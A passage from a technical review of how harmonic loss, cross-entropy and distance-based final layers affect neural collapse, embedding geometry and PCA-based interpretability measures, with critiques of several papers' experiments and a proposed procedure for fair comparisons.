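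The measure doesn't explain everything. Under cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, the class means have an effective rank of only 57.1 even after centring, whereas equally spaced means would have 99. Yet Papyan and colleagues saw collapse on the same datasets, and they used the same type of network on CIFAR-10.

Koromilas and colleagues blame the freedom to shrink the weight vectors and lengthen the representations. Training can then lower the cross-entropy loss by raising the scores, without improving the angles. That is probably part of the answer, but weight decay usually applies to the earlier layers too, so it also penalizes lengthening the representations.

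Convergence is also slow. Soudry and colleagues proved that, for fixed representations, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks as 1/ln t after t steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it.

The training set-ups also differ. Koromilas and colleagues used random crops that could keep as little as 20% of an image, so the network rarely received the same input twice, and mapping all those crops to a single point is harder. Their weight decay was 0.0001, a fifth of the value Papyan and colleagues used on CIFAR. Neither paper varies these two settings separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

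### What alignment costs

If every dog photograph had the same representation, a new classifier could not use that representation to tell a poodle from a beagle. Collapse could therefore make a network worse at tasks other than the one it was trained for. Koromilas and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues (2021) as reporting such a trade-off when a network trained on broad classes has to distinguish finer classes within them.

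*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data goes with worse performance, both on new data of the same kind and on other tasks. In one example, the representations of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fail to collapse on test images. A weight vector can therefore match the mean of the training examples in its class and still be some distance from the representations of new images.

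The 2026 results show the opposite. Koromilas and colleagues froze networks trained with each loss and fitted new linear classifiers on eight other datasets. The average scores were 67.0 for cross-entropy, 68.3 for NTCE, 68.7 for NormFace and 70.7 for NONL. About 40% of NONL's advantage over cross-entropy comes from one dataset, Cars, where it scored 38.1 against 25.9. Without Cars, NONL's average is still higher, at 75.4 against 72.8 for cross-entropy.

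ETF + DR fixes the weight vectors in the ideal arrangement but averaged only 54.6 on the transfer tests, with 9.8 on Cars, so good geometry in the last layer isn't enough for good transfer. Alignment doesn't explain the differences among the other losses either. NormFace, NTCE and NONL all have an alignment error of 0.01 on CIFAR-100 but differ by up to 2.4 points in transfer, although the transfer tests used different networks from the ones in the table.

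These results don't settle the disagreement with the 2021 work. Koromilas and colleagues tested the usual kind of transfer, from a large dataset to smaller ones, and they say their evaluation doesn't cover transfer from broad classes to finer ones. Cars requires fine distinctions, and NONL gained most there, which is some evidence against the worry. A more direct test would be to train a model with each loss on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, then check how well the frozen representations separate the original 100 classes.

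## What do direct comparisons of losses report?

Two studies compare harmonic loss with other losses by training the same networks with each. Baek and colleagues cover five small reasoning tasks, a language model and ImageNet. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) puts other distances into the harmonic formula and tests them on image classifiers and language models.

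Both studies mostly measure the vectors that a network assigns to its inputs (embeddings in the first study, representations in the second). Neither reports the length or sparsity of the class weight vectors in these larger networks. GPT-2 is a partial exception because its embeddings are also its class weight vectors.

### Five small tasks

Baek and colleagues chose tasks with a known mathematical structure:

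- **Grid:** complete a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid of points.
- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 31.
- **Equivalence classes:** decide whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 5.
- **Family tree:** name someone's parent, grandparent or sibling in a tree of 127 people.
- **Permutations:** combine two ways of reordering four items into one.

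With each loss, they trained both a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of fully connected layers, and a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each input had an embedding of 16 numbers. The harmonic networks used n = 1, and all the networks had a penalty on the size of the embeddings as well as ordinary weight decay.

Baek and colleagues plot the embeddings for 20 random seeds per network and report the PC2 EV of each run. The table gives the median of those values, with the range in brackets, as percentages.

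| Task | MLP, cross-entropy | MLP, harmonic | Transformer, cross-entropy | Transformer, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 45.5 (35–63) | 100 (51–100) | 60.5 (38–80) | 64 (30–96) |
| Equivalence classes | 96.5 (86–98) | 80.5 (64–92) | 91.5 (87–97) | 94 (79–97) |
| Family tree | 29 (27–32) | 51 (41–60) | 26 (24–27) | 39 (34–46) |
| Permutations | 38.5 (32–46) | 37.5 (27–86) | 32.5 (29–41) | 37 (27–42) |

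On the grid task, the harmonic transformer reaches 100% in 19 of 20 runs and 99% in the other, compared with 68–81% for the cross-entropy transformer. The harmonic MLP also recovers the flat grid.

For modular addition, a natural arrangement of the 31 numbers is a circle. A circle fits in a plane, so a PC2 EV of 100% is a sensible target. The harmonic MLP reaches it in 14 of 20 runs and scores 51–61% in the other six, while the cross-entropy MLP never gets above 63%. The lower scores needn't mean disorder, because a network could place the numbers on two circles at once, each in its own plane and with the numbers in a different order. Two circles of equal size would give a PC2 EV of 50%.

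The transformers differ less on this task, although Baek and colleagues call the harmonic version's explained variance "generally much higher". Eight of the harmonic transformer's 20 runs exceed 80%, and no cross-entropy run does. But its two lowest runs, at 30% and 36%, are below every cross-entropy run.

The two losses differ most consistently on the family tree, where their ranges don't overlap in either architecture. Baek and colleagues say that only the harmonic MLP recovers the shape of the tree, but even for that model, about half the variance lies outside the plane they plot.

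On equivalence classes, the order reverses for the MLP, with 64–92% for harmonic loss and 86–98% for cross-entropy. Baek and colleagues still judge the harmonic groups cleaner, because the cross-entropy groups look stretched or incomplete. This is reasonable because five tight, equally spaced groups would score only 50%, but on this task they are judging from the pictures and against their own measure.

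In the permutation results, the MLP medians for the two losses are almost equal, but four harmonic runs score 60% or more and no cross-entropy run does. In the cleanest pattern, the 24 permutations form six clusters of four, and permutations in the same cluster differ only by swapping two pairs of items at once. To find such patterns, Baek and colleagues compared each plot with more than 50 groupings from the mathematics of permutations and coloured it by the one that fitted best. With so many groupings to choose from, some plots will look orderly by chance.

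### Learning speed

The same experiments test for grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Baek and colleagues record when training and test accuracy each first stay above 90% for 20 epochs in a row. On modular addition and permutations, the cross-entropy MLP reaches this point much later on test data than on training data, whereas most harmonic runs reach it on both at nearly the same time.

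In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Baek and colleagues say they left out runs that never reached 90%. The caption in the published version doesn't mention this. If the published plot also leaves out those runs, a loss that often fails altogether could look better there than it is.

They also vary the share of the data used for training and find that harmonic models need a similar amount of data or much less. These results come from a single seed per network.

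A separate experiment on modular addition tests whether cross-entropy just needs more weight decay. Without weight decay, the cross-entropy MLP often fails on new data. With a weight decay of 0.5, it succeeds after a long delay, but its embeddings form only an approximate circle. The harmonic MLP learns quickly without weight decay, and its embeddings form a perfect circle. Two settings aren't a thorough search, but the result makes it less likely that poorly chosen weight decay explains the whole difference between the losses.

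The explanation is less certain. In the first version, Baek and colleagues write that the finite convergence point "results in" faster convergence, better generalisation and more interpretable representations. In the published version, they write only that it "may be responsible" for faster convergence, better generalisation and the circular shape.

### Distance or HarMax?

Harmonic loss scores classes by distance instead of dot product, and it turns the scores into probabilities with HarMax instead of softmax. For the published version, Baek and colleagues added an ablation to test these two changes separately. They trained MLPs on the grid and modular addition tasks with all four combinations of scoring method and probability function, and they show four seeds for each.

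On the grid, Euclidean distance or HarMax alone works as well as the full harmonic loss. On modular addition, either one alone gives a better-looking circle than plain cross-entropy, but PC2 EV stays well below 100%, so the best result requires both. Baek and colleagues don't explain how they feed dot products into HarMax. Unlike distances, dot products can be negative, and a larger one means a better match.

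They also tried every exponent n from 1 to 10 on these two tasks. The grid hardly changes with n. For modular addition, n = 1 works well for the MLP, but the transformer forms tighter circles at somewhat higher values. The harmonic transformer used n = 1 in the main experiment, which may partly explain why its results there vary so much.

Comparing harmonic loss with other alternatives to cross-entropy would show whether it behaves differently from them. Baek and colleagues say they compared it with a contrastive loss and with spherical loss, a form of normalised softmax. However, the captions of the figures they refer to list the four ablation losses again, so it is hard to tell what the results were.

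### A small language model

Baek and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, one with harmonic loss and the other with cross-entropy. Each version trained for 10,000 steps, with 480 blocks of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 4.9 billion tokens in total. The final validation loss was 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy. The corresponding perplexities were 23.2 and 23.5, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

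The difference is too small to count as an advantage. The harmonic run also had a peak learning rate ten times as high and a warm-up half as long, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The result does show that a harmonic model with about 50,000 classes can perform about as well as a standard one at this size.

The harmonic model has a lower parallelogram loss than the standard model on all twelve lists of word pairs. Agreement across twelve relations is better evidence than one chosen example, but all twelve come from the same pair of trained models. Baek and colleagues add that the harmonic model's parallelograms look more rectangular and the standard model's look flat, but flatness doesn't affect the parallelogram loss.

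At the output of layer 6, halfway through the network, the results are less clear. Compared with the standard model, the harmonic model has more parallelograms that are nearly perfect but also more that are very bad. Baek and colleagues attribute this heavier tail to HarMax, whose probabilities fall off as a power of distance rather than exponentially. They leave open whether it is "a feature or a bug".

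Their plot of capitalised words shows that in layer 6 of the harmonic model, a word and its capitalised form tend to fall on the same point, while the standard model keeps them apart. If "cat" coincides with "Cat" and "dog" with "Dog", the parallelogram loss is zero, but no direction in the plot represents capitalisation. Some of the harmonic model's near-perfect scores may therefore come from relations that are no longer visible in the plot.

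Baek and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal vectors to predict whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2) and whether it is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

| Task and layer | Cross-entropy | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|
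| SST-2, layer 0 | 76.2 ± 1.5 | 77.9 ± 1.1 |
| CoLA, layer 0 | 73.9 ± 1.0 | 74.3 ± 1.0 |
| SST-2, layer 6 | 79.9 ± 1.3 | 79.9 ± 1.7 |
| CoLA, layer 6 | 78.2 ± 1.7 | 77.1 ± 4.2 |

Only sentiment at layer 0 shows a difference larger than either margin, and that difference is small. Better parallelograms did not make these two properties noticeably easier to read out.

### ImageNet

Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs with each loss. With harmonic loss, the model ranked the correct class first on 75.08% of the validation images and in the top five on 92.12%. With cross-entropy, the figures were 74.17% and 91.88%.

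Both results are below the 77.6% that they quote for cross-entropy from Khosla and colleagues (2020), so a better training recipe could easily change their order. The experiment shows that harmonic loss works with 1,000 classes of photographs, but Baek and colleagues report no measure of interpretability for these networks.

### Nine distances

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* compares nine distances between a representation and a class weight vector. The last column gives the distance between (3, 1) and (1, 2).

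| Distance | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | straight-line distance | 2.24 |
| Manhattan | sum of the absolute differences | 3 |
| Chebyshev | largest single difference | 2 |
| Minkowski | family that includes the three above; here with p = 3 | 2.08 |
| Cosine | 1 minus the cosine of the angle | 0.29 |
| Bray–Curtis | sum of the absolute differences, divided by the sum of all absolute entries | 0.43 |
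| Canberra | the same division, but entry by entry before adding up | 0.83 |
| Hamming | share of entries that differ, with a smooth substitute for training | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | Euclidean distance after evening out the spread of the data | depends on the data |

Several of these have more than one version, so the statistical tests compare Euclidean distance with 17 alternatives. The image datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and a set of Marathi sign language hand signs (43 classes). Each dataset is used with four networks: an MLP, a small convolutional network (CNN), ResNet-50 and PVT, a transformer for images. Within each comparison, only the final layer and loss change. The exponent is always 1.

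### Which formula did the experiments use?

The paper describes its final layer in two incompatible ways. In the main text, as in Baek and colleagues' definition, the probability of a class is proportional to 1/dⁿ. The appendix describes code that applies softmax to the negative distances, which makes the probability proportional to e⁻ᵈ.

For distances of 1, 2 and 4, the first rule gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 at n = 1, and the second gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Doubling the distances leaves the first rule's probabilities unchanged but changes the second's to 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Under the second rule, a representation that coincides with its class weight vector still has a positive loss. A network with hidden layers can reduce that loss by moving the classes further apart, so training again favors larger weights. The paper's theorem about finite weights covers only the first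 rule.

Softmax over negative distances seems the more likely rule, because the appendix is more specific and repeats its description for image and language models. The language results also suggest this, since with n = 1 and about 50,000 tokens, the first rule gives a token a high probability only if its vector almost exactly matches the representation.

However, the paper's own test on modular addition suggests the opposite. An MLP with the Euclidean layer forms a near-perfect circle with a PC2 EV of about 100%, compared with 20–30% under cross-entropy, and it shows no grokking. Most of the other distances give similar circles. In Baek and colleagues' ablation, the Euclidean layer with softmax fell well short of 100%, so either this experiment used the 1/dⁿ rule instead, or the ablation result doesn't hold in a different set-up. Until the code shows which is true, the results below are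 evidence about distance-based final layers, and only possibly about harmonic loss itself.

### Euclidean distance against cross-entropy

The appendix tables cover twelve of the twenty combinations of dataset and network. In each cell below, the first number is for cross-entropy and the second for the Euclidean layer.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | PC2 EV (%) | PCA@90% |
|---|---|---|---|
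| MNIST, MLP | 97.6 / 98.0 | 56.6 / 35.8 | 10.3 / 9.0 |
| MNIST, CNN | 97.8 / 98.3 | 58.6 / 44.1 | 10.7 / 20.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 99.1 / 99.3 | 42.0 / 100.0 | 50 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 54.0 / 48.7 | 34.7 / 43.0 | 47 / 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 62.8 / 65.0 | 68.8 / 65.8 | 9 / 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 84.3 / 91.9 | 25.7 / 68.3 | 50 / 25.5 |
| CIFAR-100, MLP | 26.2 / 11.9 | 28.5 / 24.4 | 50 / 50 |
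| CIFAR-100, CNN | 38.0 / 24.1 | 45.9 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 50 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 70.1 / 70.5 | 10.7 / 43.0 | 50 / 33.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PVT | 39.9 / 28.6 | 9.7 / 84.1 | 50 / 4 |
| Marathi signs, ResNet-50 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 45.1 / 27.9 | 15.5 / 50 |
| Marathi signs, PVT | 99.7 / 99.9 | 21.4 / 50.4 | 24.8 / 14.3 |

PC2 EV rises in six cases and falls in six. It falls in all three CNNs and rises in both PVTs and in three of the four ResNets, so the effect seems to depend more on the network than on the loss.

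Accuracy drops sharply on CIFAR-100 except with ResNet-50. The largest gain, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, is partly due to a weak baseline. Cross-entropy reaches only 84.3% there, while Koromilas and colleagues got 94.6% from a smaller ResNet on the same dataset, though with much longer training.

None of the PCA@90% values is above 50, even though ResNet-50's representations have 2,048 dimensions, so a value of 50 probably means "50 or more". A reported fall from 50 to 5 could therefore understate a much larger one, and two networks that both score 50 could have very different actual values.

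The averages also seem to hide large differences between runs. The paper lists the Euclidean ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 twice, once with a PC2 EV of 56.8% and 25.5 components and once with 43.0% and 33.7 components. These figures fit an average of two runs and an average of the same two plus a third. If so, the third run has a PC2 EV of about 15% and needs 50 components. The first two runs need 51 in total, most likely 1 for one run and 50 for the other.

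On this reading, one run put nearly all its variance into a single direction and two spread it widely, so the average of 43% doesn't describe any of them. All three had about the same accuracy, 70–71%. Checking how often this happens would require the results of individual runs, which Baek and colleagues report but this paper doesn't.

### Cosine and Bray–Curtis distance

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* recommends cosine distance as the best all-round choice for images, and its ResNet-50 results support this. On CIFAR-100, the more accurate of the two cosine versions has an accuracy of 73.8% and a PC2 EV of 59.2%, and it needs only 8 components to explain 90% of the variance. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 92.6%, 75.6% and 5. This version also beats cross-entropy on all three measures on MNIST and the Marathi signs.

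The abstract's claim that cosine distances improve accuracy "consistently" is too strong. On CIFAR-100, the better cosine version reaches 12.4% accuracy with the MLP, compared with 26.2% for cross-entropy, and 26.0% with the CNN, compared with 38.0%.

The normalised version of Bray–Curtis distance compresses representations even more. In the eight combinations the tables report for it, its PC2 EV ranges from 71% to 98% and always exceeds that of cross-entropy. The MLPs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 need only one component. On CIFAR-100, though, this distance lowers accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in each of the three networks with reported results.

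### Other established losses

The paper also tests five established alternatives to plain cross-entropy. Two of them, focal loss and label smoothing, were mentioned earlier. Center loss adds a penalty on the squared distance between each representation and a learned centre for its class. The confidence penalty lowers the loss when the model spreads its probability over more classes. ArcFace is normalised softmax with a margin added to the angle between the representation and the true class's weight vector, which pushes the classes further apart.

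The next table gives accuracy, PC2 EV and PCA@90% for two of the combinations. Where the paper lists several settings of a loss, the table uses the most accurate one. A dash means that the paper lists no setting of that loss among the most accurate losses.

| Loss | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Marathi signs, PVT |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.1 / 10.7 / 50 | 99.65 / 21.4 / 24.8 |
| Focal loss | 73.5 / 14.7 / 50 | 99.97 / 27.5 / 19.3 |
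| Label smoothing | 72.6 / 14.7 / 50 | 99.92 / 11.9 / 35 |
| Center loss | – | 99.95 / 18.2 / 29.7 |
| Confidence penalty | – | 99.95 / 15.0 / 33.7 |
| ArcFace | 71.7 / 60.6 / 48.3 | 99.97 / 11.3 / 36 |
| Cosine | 73.8 / 59.2 / 8 | 99.91 / 55.5 / 7 |
| Euclidean | 70.5 / 43.0 / 33.7 | 99.94 / 50.4 / 14.3 |

Focal loss nearly matches the accuracy of cosine distance on CIFAR-100 and slightly exceeds it on the Marathi signs, so higher accuracy doesn't require a distance-based layer. Focal loss has a much smaller effect on compression than cosine distance does. Center loss was designed to make each class compact, but its PC2 EV on the hand signs is slightly lower than that of cross-entropy. This can happen because compact classes can still lie in many different directions.

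On CIFAR-100 with PVT, focal loss (40.2%) and the confidence penalty (40.0%) are about as accurate as cross-entropy. Ranking the losses by compression alone would put the Euclidean layer first, because it has by far the highest PC2 EV, but it also has the lowest accuracy of the losses listed, at under 30%.

### Statistical tests

The paper compares each alternative distance with Euclidean distance in 16 combinations of dataset and network. It uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences fall in one direction more than chance would explain.

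Normalised Bray–Curtis has the largest median gain in accuracy over Euclidean distance, at 0.5 percentage points. The two cosine versions gain 0.2 and 0.1 points, and none of these three gains is significant. Several distances do significantly worse than Euclidean before correction for multiple tests, including one version of Mahalanobis with a median drop of 65 points.

Seven distances differ significantly from Euclidean in PCA@90%, again before correction. But the table's signs are almost certainly reversed relative to its caption. According to the caption, a positive number means a distance needs more components than Euclidean, which would make normalised Bray–Curtis worse by a median of 12.8. In the individual results, it needs fewer in seven of eight cases.

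None of the paper's p-values is below 0.05 after adjustment for the number of tests, but its conclusion still cites the Wilcoxon tests as support for the interpretability results. Large differences, such as 5 components versus 50, may well be real, but these tests don't establish a general pattern. They also compare the other distances only with Euclidean distance, so they can't show whether distance-based layers differ from cross-entropy.

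### Language models with other distances

The language experiments use versions of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2 with about 110 to 500 million parameters, and a larger GPT-2 with about 2 billion. Each model trains on OpenWebText for up to 10,000 steps, BERT by filling in hidden words and the others by predicting the next token. The paper shows the share of variance in the first five principal components only in charts scaled relative to the Euclidean layer.

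On those charts, cosine and Minkowski distance concentrate the variance more than cross-entropy does in BERT and GPT-2. The paper says none of the options offers "a satisfactory trade-off" for Qwen2, yet its conclusion lists Qwen2 among the models that cosine distance markedly improves. For the largest GPT-2, cross-entropy and the two distances shown have nearly the same loss curves.

For its language models, the paper uses Minkowski distance with p = 2, which is the same as Euclidean distance, so the two should perform alike apart from random variation and details of the code. Instead, the paper reports that on Qwen2 Minkowski has the best perplexity while Euclidean has the best effective rank and the steadiest training, and that in BERT and GPT-2 Minkowski gives more structured representations than Euclidean. Similar gaps between cosine and Euclidean distance in the same charts may therefore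 not mean much either.

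## Do the measures agree on which loss is more interpretable?

The measures don't always agree, and some of them can't. Koromilas and colleagues give K − 1 as the ideal effective rank for the means of K classes, which is the highest value those means can reach. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* counts representations that need fewer dimensions as more interpretable, and Baek and colleagues describe compact representations as having "fewer uninterpretable components". A loss that brings the effective rank of a ten-class network's means closer to 9 therefore makes its representations less compact.

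### What perfect collapse would score

Suppose K equally common classes have collapsed completely, so that all the variance comes from differences between the class means, and the means are equally spaced. In one such arrangement, the mean of class k has a 1 in position k and 0s elsewhere. Any two of these means are √2 apart, and every other equally spaced arrangement of K points is a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy of this one.

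The average of the points has 1/K in each position, so the entries of a point's difference from the average add up to zero. Now take any direction u of length one whose entries also add up to zero. The coordinate of class k along u is simply uₖ. These coordinates average to zero, and their variance is

(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_K²)/K = 1/K

which is the same for every choice of u. There are K − 1 such directions at right angles to one another, so K − 1 components share the variance equally and

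PC2 EV = 2/(K − 1).

When ten classes are equally far apart, their variance is split equally among nine principal components. The first two hold 22% of it, and PCA@90%, the number of components needed to reach 90%, is 9 because eight hold only 89%. With a hundred classes, the first two components hold 2% and PCA@90% is 90. Three classes can be equally far apart and still have all their variance in two components, because an equilateral triangle is flat.

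Counting components and measuring closeness to collapse can rank two losses in opposite orders. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* uses a hand-sign dataset with 43 classes. If the classes were equally common, a fully collapsed network would need 38 components to explain 90% of the variance. ResNet-50 needs 36 when trained with label smoothing and 15.5 with cross-entropy, at almost the same accuracy (99.97% and 99.98%). The paper's table lists the 36 components as a change of −132%, meaning a large deterioration. Judged by closeness to collapse, label smoothing did better, and Zhou and colleagues proved that collapse is optimal for that loss in their simplified setting. The label-smoothed network hasn't fully collapsed, though, since its PC2 EV is 17.6% and full collapse would give about 5%.

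The two PCA measures can disagree. With the MLP on MNIST, cross-entropy has the higher PC2 EV (56.6%, against 35.8% for the Euclidean layer), but the Euclidean layer has the lower PCA@90% (9, against 10.3). This can happen when one network has a dominant component and a long tail. For example, variances of 50, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10 give a PC2 EV of 60% and a PCA@90% of 5, while four variances of 25 give 50% and 4. A collapsed ten-class network has a PC2 EV of 22% and a PCA@90% of 9. The Euclidean layer is closer to both values than cross-entropy is, so its lower PC2 EV may be a good sign.

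In its language experiments, the same paper counts both a high effective rank and a large share of variance in the first five components as good. But both measures are calculated from the same variances, so a high value of one limits how high the other can be. In a model with 768 dimensions, the effective rank can be at most about 640 if the first five components hold 10% of the variance, 124 if they hold half, and 11 if they hold 90%.

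### Five groups of numbers

The equivalence-class task of Baek and colleagues sorts 40 numbers into five groups of eight. By the formula above, five tight, equally spaced groups have a PC2 EV of 50%. Both MLP medians exceed this target, but the harmonic loss median is lower and therefore closer to it. Baek and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy groups look "elongated" because cross-entropy does not reward reducing irrelevant variation to zero.

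Irrelevant variation can raise the score. Suppose the centres of the five groups have a variance of 1 along each of four components. If the numbers also scatter around their centres with a variance of 8 along two of these components, the total variances become 9, 9, 1 and 1. PC2 EV rises from 50% to 90%, and PCA@90% falls from 4 to 2. Both changes would count as improvements, although the groups now overlap when plotted on the first two components.

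Tight groups can also score highly, and five of them at the corners of a regular pentagon have a PC2 EV of 100%. A score of 90% could therefore come from either smeared groups or a slightly imperfect pentagon. In a regular pentagon, each group is about 1.6 times as far from two of the others as from its two neighbours, although nothing in this task makes remainder 0 more like remainder 1 than remainder 2.

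The silhouette score measures grouping directly. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other group, subtracts the average distance to the rest of the point's own group, and divides by the larger of the two. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Baek and colleagues use it on the permutation task to choose among candidate groupings. It would be better evidence on the equivalence classes, because the task fixes those five groups before training.

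### When two dimensions are enough

It is right to aim for few dimensions when the task needs only a few. To complete a parallelogram on a grid, a network can add and subtract the horizontal positions of the three given points, then do the same with the vertical positions, so two numbers per point are enough. Modular addition also needs only two dimensions, because the numbers can be placed around a circle, where adding 5, for example, turns every point by the same angle.

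A researcher can work out in advance what a correct arrangement would score:

| Arrangement | PC2 EV | PCA@90% | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, or one circle | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Two circles of equal size | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Five equally spaced groups | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Six equally spaced groups | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| Ten equally spaced groups | 22% | 9 | 9 |
| A hundred equally spaced groups | 2% | 90 | 99 |

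Some tasks allow more than one answer, such as one circle or two for modular addition. Baek and colleagues report a particularly clean pattern of six groups for permutations, so a permutation run that scores 86% isn't obviously better than one that scores 40%. The family tree task has no equally obvious target, so its scores are harder to judge, even though they separate the two losses most consistently.

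### What else differs between two trained models

Even with the right target, a difference between two models may come from other training choices rather than the loss. Accuracy is the first thing to check, because a network that has learned fewer distinctions may need fewer dimensions. This could explain why PVT with the Euclidean layer had both high compression and low accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The most obvious problem with the GPT-2 comparison is that the harmonic run used a learning rate ten times as large as the cross-entropy run's. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the harmonic model's faster start. It could also affect the parallelograms, because the larger steps act directly on the embeddings that the parallelogram loss measures. A cross-entropy run at the higher rate and a harmonic run at the lower one would help separate the effect of the loss from that of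 the learning rate. Using the same rate for both losses might not be fair either, since a rate that suits one may not suit the other.

Within each comparison, *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* uses the same batch size, schedule, initialisation scheme and early-stopping rule for every loss. But training stops once accuracy has not improved for 10 to 25 epochs, depending on the dataset, so two losses may still train for different lengths of time. This could matter a lot for cross-entropy, because Papyan and colleagues found that collapse continues long after the training error is almost zero. Some runs are also very short. The CNN gets at most about 320 updates on MNIST (40 epochs in batches of 8,192 images), while ResNet-50 can get about 11,800.

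The paper's four networks differ in optimiser and weight decay as well as architecture. The MLP and CNN use Adam without weight decay, PVT uses AdamW with a decay of 0.01, and ResNet-50 uses gradient descent with momentum and a decay of 0.0001. When the Euclidean layer raises PC2 EV in one network and lowers it in another, the difference could be due to the optimiser or the weight decay.

Identical settings can also affect the losses differently. The paper leaves all distances unscaled so that only the geometry should vary. But if the final layer applies softmax to negative distances, as the appendix describes, a cosine distance, which is never more than 2, could not give any of CIFAR-100's 100 classes a probability above 7%. Euclidean distance has no such limit. An example that the cosine network already classifies correctly would therefore keep changing the weights almost as much as one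 it gets wrong. This effect would come as much from the temperature (the factor that sets how sharply scores become probabilities) as from the angle.

The number of attempts also favors the distance layers, because the paper tries 18 of them and only one version of plain cross-entropy. If all 19 were equally good, cross-entropy would come first by chance about 5% of the time.

Results from only a few seeds can also mislead by chance. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, 14 of the 20 harmonic MLPs formed a perfect circle on modular addition. At that rate, a researcher who ran only three seeds would see three perfect circles about a third of the time and might conclude that the loss always produces them.

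Initialisation and preprocessing need the same care in comparisons of sparsity, because in the digit model either can change the number of near-zero weights without changing any prediction on the training images.

### A procedure for comparing losses

Much of the recent guidance on checking interpretability methods applies here, though most of it concerns other tools. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability as standards, and argues that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three. PC2 EV is easy to reproduce, but the claim that a higher value means a more interpretable model isn't falsifiable until someone specifies what value the right structure would have.

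A fair comparison could go as follows.

1. Choose the measures, and the values that count as good, before training. Koromilas and colleagues include a measure that compares how evenly the class weight vectors and the class means are spread, with an ideal value of 0. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.13 for cross-entropy and 0.30 for all three losses that use vectors of length one, which is the reverse of their main result. They explain that this measure mostly reflects overall entropy and not the geometry of collapse. They may be right, but the explanation would be more convincing if it had come before the results.

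2. Tune each loss separately, with the same number of attempts. Try the same range of learning rates and weight decays for each, along with a range of exponents or temperatures where the loss has one. Select the settings by validation accuracy and not by the interpretability measure, then compare models of similar accuracy at several points in training.

3. Remove the freedoms that leave predictions unchanged. With softmax, subtract the average weight vector from every class's vector. With harmonic loss and hidden layers, divide the weight norms by the typical length of a representation. If the last hidden layer is linear, also rotate the trained vectors at random several times and count the near-zero entries each time. The original count means something only if it is clearly higher than the rotated ones.

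4. Use the same inputs for every model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines automated scores for written descriptions of a network's features. With one of these scores, repeated random draws ranked the features less consistently than chance would. PC2 EV is a simpler calculation, but it also depends on the inputs. Adding more photographs of dogs to the sample changes the variances even if the network stays the same.

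5. Report several measures, and publish the full list of variances. Anyone can then compute PC2 EV, PCA@90% or the effective rank from it, without a cap at 50 components.

6. Include an untrained network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is a checklist for methods that divide a prediction among the inputs. It asks researchers to report what happens to a method's output when they randomise the model's weights or the training data, and it warns against strong claims from a method that hardly reacts to the weights.

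7. Test the measures on known structure, then spoil that structure on purpose. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) does this for metrics that score descriptions of single units. Its tests leave out correct labels or add extra ones, and a sound metric should then give a lower score. Many metrics from earlier work fail. PC2 EV fails a similar test in the five-group example, where scattering the numbers raised it.

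8. Run many seeds and publish every result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends separating the findings that hold across all seeds from those that depend on the seed, and reporting both.

The untrained baseline in step 6 can change how the existing results look. The first two principal components of random 16-number embeddings hold more than 2/16 (12.5%) of the variance, because a small random sample always spreads further in some directions than in others, and PCA picks out those directions. For normally distributed entries, a standard approximation from random matrix theory gives roughly 33% for 24 embeddings, 30% for 31 and 20% for 127.

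On the permutation task, which has 24 permutations, the transformer's median PC2 EV was 32.5% with cross-entropy, about what random embeddings would score, and only slightly higher with harmonic loss, at 37%. Even a good solution with six equally spaced groups would score only 40%, so PC2 EV barely separates good solutions from noise on this task, and the low scores don't show that the networks learned nothing. On the family tree, with 127 people, the harmonic MLP's median of 51% is well above the random level.

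None of these steps shows whether the network uses the dimensions that a measure counts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two tests for this. A necessity test measures how much performance the model loses when a component is removed, and a sufficiency test measures how much remains when only that component is kept. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* also suggests removing a principal component and retesting the model.

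A good first test would be to take the six harmonic runs on modular addition with a PC2 EV of 51–61%, remove everything outside the first two components, and measure accuracy. If a network can still add, it didn't need the rest of the variance, and it was fair to count the low PC2 EV against it. If its accuracy drops sharply, the network was using the other dimensions, perhaps for a second circle, and it would be a mistake to call them uninterpretable.

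## Does a large weight show what a class looks like?

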